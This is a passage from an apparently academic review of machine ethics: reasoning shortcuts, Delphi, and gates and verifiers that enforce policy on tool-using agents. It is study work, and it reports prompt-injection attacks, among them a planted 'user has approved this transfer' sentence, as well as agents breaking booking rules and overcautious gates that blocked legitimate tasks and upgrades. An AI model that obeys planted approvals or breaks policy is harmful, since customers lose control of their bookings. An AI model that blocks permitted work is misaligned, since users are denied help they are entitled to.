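The number of concept labels needed to exclude every shortcut grows in proportion to the number of concept combinations. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there could be 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. These counts probably overstate the problem, because they are based on the assumption that the network can attach any description to any scene. A network that has learned to recognise pedestrians beside a green light will often recognise them beside a red one.

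### How often networks take them

In 2023, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested DeepProbLog and two methods that use rules as a loss. On the task with three yes-or-no concepts, every network that learned to answer well had learned a shortcut, even though the training data were complete. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of the networks that answered well had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. When the researchers made the networks read each concept separately, for example by using one digit classifier for both images, no network took a shortcut.

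This was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In one test, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The researchers measured quality with F1, a score that falls with missed cases and false alarms and reaches 100 for perfect recognition. The networks scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but below 1 on the digits themselves. No single remedy solved the problem, but a combination of three brought DeepProbLog's digit score to 96.

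DeepProbLog read digits better when it was trained on two related tasks instead of one. Its digit score was 0 when it learned only to add a few pairs of digits, 38 when it learned only to multiply them, and 99.8 when it learned both. Learning both helps because a wrong reading that gives the right sum will usually give the wrong product.

The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on images of real driving, with 21 concepts and four possible actions.

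| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a term that discourages the network from overusing a few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts trained first, then left unchanged | 64.8 | 60.3 |

A team that wanted the best driving decisions would choose the second row, where the concepts are poor. Adding concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3. The resulting concept score, near 60, is still low for a rule that people's lives depend on, though it is an average and does not show how well the network recognised pedestrians. For left turns, part of the problem was that annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

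### Checking the rules for symmetries

A designer can look for reasoning shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace them to symmetries in the rules. Swapping the two terms in "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" does not change what the rule requires, so a network cannot learn from the rule which is which.

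Their small example has four images, of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only constraints are that the first and last digits add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. If every image must get a different digit, eight assignments satisfy the constraints, but only one is intended. Fixing the second digit as 1 leaves two assignments, because the third digit must then be 2 and the outer digits can still be swapped. Takemura and colleagues say four remain, which is correct only if two images may share a digit.

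They prove that if the rules determine the intended reading, no swap of two terms can turn one valid reading into another. But rules that prevent every such swap can still allow a wrong reading. Suppose a network learns the names of traffic lights from three rules about their order: green follows red, amber follows green, and red follows amber. Swapping any two names breaks the order. But the network can still call red "green", green "amber" and amber "red", which satisfies all three rules but would make a car drive through red lights.

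Takemura and colleagues therefore use an answer set program to search for every valid reading. If it finds more than one, a second procedure adds constraints until only the intended reading is left, which takes at most one round for each unwanted reading. Deciding whether the rules allow a shortcut is as hard in the worst case as checking a plan for do-no-harm, since both problems are co-NP-complete. Finding the smallest repair is also hard. The designer can instead ask people to label some of the ambiguous outputs. In favourable cases the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings, but in the worst case people must label every ambiguous output.

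The check applies only where the rules are explicit and the designer can state their intended meaning. It shows whether a network could learn the wrong meaning and still satisfy the rules, but not whether a particular network has.

The driving case suggests including emergencies in the original training, with the correct action for each. The ambulance rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently, so it breaks the symmetry that caused the accident. A network that confused the two would then make mistakes the engineers could see. This training would require images of emergency vehicles at red lights both with and without pedestrians, which are rare.

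The system can at least detect any ambiguity that remains. The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues describes ensembles, groups of networks trained on the same task. If some networks classify an object as a pedestrian and others classify it as a red light, the disagreement is a reason for the ambulance to stop. Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that needs little labelling.

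### Exceptions and contrary-to-duty norms

The hospital's rules about the horn are harder to turn into a loss than a plain prohibition. Suppose the rule is "no horn unless there is an emergency", and the probabilities are 0.8 for the horn and 0.4 for an emergency. The robot breaks the rule with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the loss is 0.65. Training can reduce the loss by lowering the horn probability or raising the emergency probability. The slope is 1.15 for the horn and −1.54 for the emergency, so training has a stronger effect on the emergency probability. The robot described earlier could lift the ban on its horn by pressing an emergency button, but this one only has to mistake an ordinary scene for an emergency.

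Defeasible rules also depend on distinctions that a network's outputs blur. An answer set program can react to a missing fact, but a network always outputs some number, so it can't mark a fact as missing unless the designer adds a way to do so. In a defeasible logic, an exception either overrides a rule or does not, but truth values in a differentiable program can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An emergency with a value of 0.6 can leave the prohibition on sounding the horn at 0.4, and the robot must still decide whether to sound it.

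A contrary-to-duty norm can disappear from the loss altogether. Rule 3 forbids the horn near the theatre, and rule 4 requires the robot to alert the staff if it sounds the horn there anyway. As ordinary implications, they become:

- rule 3: ¬(*horn* ∧ *theatre*)
- rule 4: ¬(*horn* ∧ *theatre*) ∨ *alert*

Whenever the robot satisfies rule 3, it also satisfies rule 4. The probability that it satisfies both is therefore the probability that it satisfies rule 3, so *alert* no longer affects the loss and the network learns nothing from it about alerting staff. The designer can give each rule a separate loss and use their weighted sum, so that alerting the staff reduces the total. But the order of priority then depends on the weights, and the network can reduce both losses by failing to recognise the theatre.

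Exceptions and contrary-to-duty norms are usually safer in a symbolic program, with the network used only to supply the facts. The program can then handle the exceptions correctly, although the network may still supply wrong facts.

### Tractable probabilistic models

A program that receives uncertain facts needs information about how they are related. Suppose a car can determine that there is either a pedestrian or a red light ahead, but not both, and cannot determine which. If its network gives each an independent probability of 0.5, this implies a 25% chance of neither and a 25% chance of both. Takemura and colleagues cite work by van Krieken and others showing how this assumption of independence prevents a system from recognising its own shortcuts.

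A tractable probabilistic model represents the probability of every combination of facts, in a structure that lets a program efficiently compute many of the probabilities it needs. In the example, it can assign 0.5 to "pedestrian only", 0.5 to "red light only" and 0 to the rest. If a second camera then shows that the light is green, the probability of a pedestrian rises to 1. With separate probabilities for each fact, it would stay at 0.5.

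These models are attractive for machine ethics because they combine abilities that usually come separately. They can reason about possible situations, as a logic can, but quickly enough for a robot to use the answer. They can also learn from data, so experts do not have to write everything down but can still constrain what the models learn. Researchers have used them to find which variables in a data set are statistically related to a protected attribute such as race, as a step towards a fairer classifier. They have also learned models of moral scenarios from data and used them to compute how blameworthy an action is.

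The results so far are preliminary. The models mostly use a fixed list of yes-or-no facts and do not yet have operators for obligation, belief or intention. To include the horn rules, a modeller would have to add facts such as *prohibited(horn)* and encode the exceptions separately. Some rule sets also produce structures too large to use. A tractable model does not help anyone choose which moral principles to formalise, and it cannot correct a network that consistently misclassifies pedestrians as red lights.

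### Delphi, a learned moral judge

Delphi predicts how people would judge a situation described in ordinary language, without using a list of facts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it on a language model with 11 billion parameters (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Most of its 1.7 million training judgements are from one data set about everyday social norms. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on the system, reports that the judgements came from paid online workers and were included in the training data unchanged.

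On cases it had not seen, Delphi's judgments matched people's 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 scored 79.5% with no examples in its prompt, and GPT-3 scored 82.8% with some. Those models are now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

Delphi handles many exceptions that nobody wrote down. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test such changes of context, it was 16.1% more accurate than GPT-3. It handled exceptions to the law less well. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the early version had trouble with running a red light, which an emergency might justify but being in a hurry never does.

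Other failures came from the data. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that soon after Delphi went online, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. Delphi also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay.

To measure the bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these statements overall, and 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class. With "should have" in place of "have", it rejected only 0.2%. The first wording could be read as a claim about the world as it is, which may explain part of the difference. Delphi also classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it offensive. Most of the workers who provided the judgements used to train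 Delphi were educated, white Americans.

The team then asked people to correct Delphi's replies to the public, and so collected 200,000 more questions and answers, many about gender and race. Retraining Delphi on these reduced the rejections from 1.3% to 0.7%.

*A Word on Machine Ethics (2021)*, a response to the first paper, objects that many of Delphi's judgements are not moral. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is medical advice, and produced "you shouldn't" for a Mormon drinking coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing psychology research that finds no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions. Even if they are right, the mixture would cause problems in a planner. If a hospital robot took its moral labels from Delphi, "bad" could mean dangerous to the patient, rude or contrary to somebody's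 faith, and its planner would have to distinguish these meanings.

### Delphi with symbolic constraints

Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid that checks Delphi's judgement against related judgements and written rules. It works in four steps:

1. It rewords the description in several ways and splits it into parts. For "performing genocide if it creates jobs", the parts are the genocide and the jobs.
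2. It collects Delphi's judgements of the whole, the rewordings and the parts. It also applies ten principles based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". A second language model infers the likely causes and effects of the event, and the program searches these for terms that bear on each principle.
3. It draws a graph with a node for each judgement and an edge between any two that conflict.
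4. A solver decides which judgements to keep, and the majority among those gives the verdict.

In the last step, the solver maximises

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢⱼ, where *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps judgement *i* and 0 otherwise. The second sum adds one point for each conflicting pair in which the solver drops at least one judgement. The weight *w*ᵢ is 3 for Delphi's judgement of the whole description or a rewording, and 1 for its judgement of a part or for a written rule. The researchers chose these weights by testing on development data.

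Suppose Delphi calls the genocide acceptable because it creates jobs, while four judgements of weight 1 conflict with this and agree with each other.

| The solver | Weight kept | Conflicts resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps everything | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 | 7 |
| drops Delphi's overall judgement | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| drops the other four | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The solver drops Delphi's judgement and the verdict is negative. With only three opposing judgements, all three options would score 6. The first two would still give a negative verdict, but the third would approve the genocide, so the verdict could depend on which tied solution the solver returned.

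These constraints are therefore soft, despite their name. "Do not kill" has a weight of 1, and the solver may discard it. The rule also applies only if the second language model identifies the event as involving killing, so it still depends on grounding.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on a set of difficult questions from the public, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary examples. The gain is modest, but the graph also lets a reviewer see which judgements conflicted and which the solver discarded. A hospital could change a rule or its weight without retraining the model. If it wanted an absolute prohibition, it would have to add a hard constraint that the solver could not violate to satisfy other constraints.

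*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) uses a similar solver to combine the views of many people. Its cases come from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask others whether they were in the wrong. A language model turns each written explanation into weighted logical statements, and the solver looks for the verdict most consistent with all of them. Unlike a majority vote, this method considers people's reasons. However, if the language model mistranslates an explanation, the solver will weigh a reason that nobody gave.

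## Translating written rules into checks with language models

In a system with explicit rules, a language model can translate moral principles or a written policy into rules that a program can check, and it can propose actions for the program to check. In Constraints-of-Thought, the search method tested on the game Risk, a model did both. Mistranslating a rule is more dangerous than proposing a forbidden action, because a correct rule can stop the action, but the program will apply a mistranslated rule every time.

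### Drafting rules for a planner

Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, present a prototype in which a person and a language model write the rules together. They start from principles such as beneficence and privacy, whose practical meaning depends on the situation. If a self-driving car's passenger urgently needs a hospital, beneficence may justify an unauthorised short cut, but on a leisure trip it may not. The system therefore drafts rules for one planning problem at a time:

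1. The user uploads the available actions and the goal, written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The user also describes the initial state, adds any assumptions and names the relevant principles.
2. The model drafts rules in ordinary language and explains each one. It also marks their ethical features, such as dishonesty, as positive or negative. The user adds, deletes or rewrites rules and rates the importance of each feature from 1 to 5.
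3. The model turns the rules into code, which the user checks against the wording.
4. A program converts the code into action costs, and an ordinary planner looks for a plan. The system shows the result beside a plan made without the rules.

The rules therefore work as penalties, not as hard constraints.

The only figures come from an earlier test of the underlying method with a DeepSeek model. The rules the model generated scored 0.82 on Sentence-BERT, which measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, and it generated code successfully 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional. As with Aijaz's comparison of cases, a similarity score can miss a single word that changes the meaning, such as "not".

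They report no study with users, so it is unknown whether reviewers would notice bad rules or rate the features consistently, or whether the final plans are ethically better. Reviewers also have to read PDDL, which the team admits most of the intended users probably cannot do.

### One rule from the policy to the gate

Company policies have received much more testing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate, a program that allows or blocks each tool call an agent makes. A tool is a function the agent can use, for example to look up a flight or cancel a booking. One of the paper's examples is the rule "destructive actions require explicit user confirmation".

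The compiler splits the policy into clauses and gives each to a language model, which completes the sentence "block when ..." and lists the tools the rule applies to. The model must choose the condition from a list prepared by a person, such as "the user has not confirmed". An earlier version let the model write rules freely, but the model sometimes reversed them and blocked the permitted case. The compiler runs the model five times and keeps only what most runs agree on.

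It then treats confirmation as a precondition, so the gate blocks the call unless it has a record of the user agreeing. The hospital's Horn rules likewise require positive evidence before permitting an action.

The next step, static verification, tests the rules before anyone uses them. It uses only the rule, the list of tools and two small tables about the conditions, so it needs no language model. For the airline, the model had attached the confirmation rule to eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so customers would have had to approve a check of their flight's status. The compiler removed those tools from the rule. In the retail policy, the model turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could have satisfied it.

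These checks repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 draft airline rules and 7 of the 53 draft retail rules. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

During a conversation, the gate takes its facts only from tool results and from what the user writes. The agent's claim that the user has agreed has no effect, because an attacker can plant a sentence such as "the user has approved this transfer" in a document, and the agent may repeat it.

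Each confirmation covers one attempt. In one conversation, a customer approved a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it apologised and transferred them to a human.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and a program checks the final state of the company's database. The agent was an open model with 26 billion parameters. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because the gate would score well on its own rules.

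| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent made a third as many changes but completed more tasks, because making a forbidden cancellation usually also causes the agent to fail the task. The drop in retail was not statistically significant. Both starting rates depend on how one reads the confirmation rule. If a single "yes" may cover several changes the agent announced together, the starting rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the rates with the gate are 2.6% and 5.3%.

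The compiler also did not apply the retail rule's confirmation requirement to the tool that changes a customer's address. This omission accounts for 13 of the 40 remaining violations.

Compiling the airline policy took 40 calls to a model on the company's own computers. After that, each decision takes about three microseconds and no model calls. The gate hinders the agent far more when its rules don't suit the work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, some rules let the agent act only on targets the user had named. In a simulated Slack workspace, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 70.5% to zero, but also reduced the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks included opening links that colleagues had posted, which the gate could not distinguish from an attacker's links.

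The authors work for the company that owns the system and have not released its code, but they published the rules it enforced. Outsiders can therefore compare the rules with the policies.

### Proving a plan before it runs

A gate that examines one tool call at a time can block an agent halfway through a task it should never have started. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a complete plan first, with branches for the possible tool results. The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy.

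Suppose an airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer has not yet flown. A language model drafts a plan that looks up the booking, checks its age and cancels if it is recent enough. The relevant specification is

∀*c* ∃*c*′: *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *same_booking*(*c*′, *c*) ∧ *unflown*(*c*′)

where *c* is a cancellation, *c*′ is a check of the flights, *c*′ ≺ *c* means that the check comes first, and *unflown* means that it found no flown flights. Dafny rejects the plan because one path reaches the cancellation without this check. The model receives the error and has eight attempts to repair the plan. If all of them fail, the agent uses the plan with the strongest partial proof.

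The proof can also cover what an agent must do later. One specification requires an agent to read back any file it writes. There is nothing to block when the agent writes the file, but the verifier can reject any plan that omits the read.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so Soteria also has a monitor that checks each call and blocks violations. After a block, the plan shows the agent which steps remain open to it. He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four models. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, where success means completing the task without any violation:

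| Benchmark | Success, no guardrail | Success, Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents (Toolathlon) | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

The best competing guardrail reached 56% on the airline tasks. Soteria cost more in conversations because it made a new plan at every turn. The unguarded agent completed 30.2% of the file tasks if violations are ignored, so following the rules meant finishing fewer tasks.

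Soteria had no violations in any test, whereas the unguarded Opus agent had 11 on the airline tasks. But the monitor enforces the same specifications that He and colleagues used to count violations, so this result was almost guaranteed. Their ablation suggests that the proofs contributed little. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the agent had 13 violations with unverified plans and 10 with verified ones. It had 12 when plans were built from reusable verified parts, and only the monitor reduced the number to zero.

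### Generating the verifier and its proof

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) proves that the checking program is correct, rather than proving something about each plan as Soteria does. In one version of the system, a strong language model reads the policy and writes three things in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs: a specification of each rule, a verifier that applies it, and a proof that the verifier's answers always agree with the specification. A person then has to compare only the specification with the policy, because Lean checks the proof that the code matches the specification.

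If a shop requires refunds to go back to the original payment source, the verifier compares the refund account with the account that made the payment before the agent can issue the refund. Other checks run alongside the agent's reasoning and interrupt it only when they find a violation. If the agent has not corrected the problem after five attempts, the system gives no answer.

Bhat and colleagues tested several sets of verifiers on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, with an open model of 30 billion parameters as the agent.

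| Verifiers | Task success | Text generated, relative to no verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| From the policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Plus rules drawn from earlier runs | 71.1% | 97% |
| Plus checks drawn from the user's request | 87.7% | 97% |
| The same full set, with policy rules proved in Lean | 83.8% | 112% |

For two rules whose violations could be read off the logs, compliance rose from 62% to 100%.

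Translating the policy accounted for only 10 of the 55 points gained. Much of the rest came from details the policy lacked. For instance, the policy allowed an agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning how the benchmark is scored.

On Agent-SafetyBench, which covers more general hazards, the policy verifiers raised the safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%. They also made the agent less helpful on some tasks it could have completed safely. The source text contained vague warnings, such as not to call tools "before obtaining the necessary information", and the generated verifiers applied them strictly.

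### Keeping a model as judge

Some rules concern what people have said to each other. An airline agent may have to offer insurance, summarise the booking and get the customer's agreement before it makes a reservation. A program that searches the conversation for "yes" would miss "go ahead" and could wrongly accept "yes, if I can get my money back". Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) estimate in *POLICYGUARD* that about two-thirds of the airline's requirements are procedural in this way.

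They therefore use a second language model as a judge. Before each call that would change the database, the judge reads the policy, a checklist generated from the policy, and the whole conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the call or blocks it and sends the agent an instruction for the next step, such as offering the insurance.

The table shows how often agents completed an airline task correctly in all four attempts. ToolGuard, the main competitor, generates ordinary code that has access to only the details of the tool call.

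| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The correct response was to refuse in 24 of the 50 tasks. Without a check, the three agents refused in all four attempts on 18, 23 and 18 of these tasks, and with PolicyGuard they each did so on all 24. None did worse on the tasks that required a change. Because there were only 50 tasks, several of the gains for individual agents could be due to chance, but the pooled results support an overall improvement.

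The judge depends on seeing the conversation. When Kang and colleagues withheld the conversation from a simpler version of the judge that had no checklist, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, because the judge could not check whether the customer had agreed.

Yu and colleagues built their own version of this judge to compare with their gate. It needed 347 model calls in 250 conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer than with the gate. Task success did not differ significantly. But when the judge was a model running on local computers, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks, compared with 32% with the gate.

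### A correct proof of the wrong rule

The main objection to formal verification applies to all these systems. A proof can show that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the text, or that either serves the rule's moral purpose.

Suppose an airline's policy says "prioritise the customer's welfare". A language model has to express this using facts in the booking system, such as prices and times. For a customer whose flight has been cancelled, it might write that the agent may book a replacement *b* only if

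*price*(*b*) ≤ *price*(*b*′) for every available flight *b*′

Lean can verify a program that enforces this perfectly. Suppose a customer is travelling to an operation at noon. One replacement flight costs £80 and lands at three in the afternoon, and another costs £140 and lands at ten in the morning. The verifier blocks the £140 flight, which the customer needs, and its proof remains valid. If the model had chosen the earliest arrival instead, this customer would reach the hospital in time, but a parent with a small child might have to leave at four in the morning to arrive an hour sooner.

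More precise rules can go wrong too. The NOMOS compiler turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a gate that blocks the tool for changing flights. The same tool also changes the cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy, so the gate blocked legitimate upgrades. The handwritten rules used to check the gate had the same error, so they counted these upgrades as violations.

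A specification can match a rule's text but still miss its purpose. The agent must ask for confirmation so that customers can decide what happens to their bookings. If the agent wrongly says that a cancellation is fully refundable and the customer says yes, a gate that checks only for the "yes" will allow the cancellation. The gate doesn't use the agent's claims as a source of facts, but the customer relied on a false claim when agreeing. The airline's policy also requires the agent to list the details first, but Yu and colleagues left this requirement out of their checker because they considered it impossible to check by machine.

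Human review is the most common response. He and colleagues spent a few hours going clause by clause through each set of policies, which contained 24 to 41 formulas. They still found incorrect and missing specifications in a later audit. Reviewers can confirm that a formula compares prices but fail to consider cases such as a customer who is due in surgery.

Tests based on cases can remind people of such customers. Yu and colleagues replay their rules over old conversations and flag a rule if it would have blocked at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs. This caught a serious mistake in a rule compiled from a telecom policy. The policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. But the 90% threshold would miss a rule that harms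 one customer in twenty. For the welfare rule, the airline would need to deliberately collect difficult cases and have people decide them without seeing the draft. The airline could also learn rules from those cases, but here the cases only need to expose a bad rule.

Designers can also leave a vague rule unformalised and have a judge apply it. A language model in that role benefits from having the original wording. When Kang and colleagues gave PolicyGuard only the generated checklist and made it block whenever an item was unmet, it blocked 60% of calls. When they restored the policy text and let it use the checklist less rigidly, it blocked 44%, partly because it could identify items that did not apply.

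Language-model judges also make mistakes. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess 159 calls, and it disagreed with their checker on 77. In 30 of these, the records showed that the judge had the facts wrong. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. Another 43 depended on how one interprets the confirmation rule. It makes sense to check deadlines and payment accounts with code, and to use a judge to decide whether a customer has agreed. The agent should ask a person when a mistake about someone's welfare would be serious.

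### From company policies to moral rules

Most of this evidence concerns company policies, since the experiments mainly measured whether agents handled bookings, orders and phone plans as a business wanted. Principles2Plan starts from moral principles, but it has the least supporting evidence.

The methods should carry over to moral rules that depend on recorded facts and the order of events. A hospital could require a record of the patient's consent before a procedure, rather than accept an agent's claim that the patient agreed. Static verification would be just as useful there. It could catch a model's mistake of turning "get a nurse's approval before acting" into a block on every tool, which would prevent the robot from calling the nurse.

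The gains in task success are less likely to carry over to moral rules. They were largest where breaking a rule also produced the wrong final database, so an agent that followed the rules was more likely to complete the task. Moral rules often forbid something that would help with the task, such as sounding a horn beside an operating theatre to deliver blood sooner. The Slack results may better indicate how much such rules can reduce task success.

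Moral rules also conflict more often, and their conflicts matter more. If two NOMOS rules require contradictory conditions for the same tool, the gate stops applying either rule to that tool. This may be acceptable for a drafting error in a returns policy, but a conflict like the one between privacy and safety in GRACE needs a ranking of the two.

An airline can also settle what its policy means by rewriting it, but nobody has that authority over "do no harm". The airline's policy may also be unfair. Suppose it allows refunds only for listed reasons, and the death of a spouse isn't listed. A human employee might make an exception for a widower, but an agent whose actions must pass a verified gate could not.
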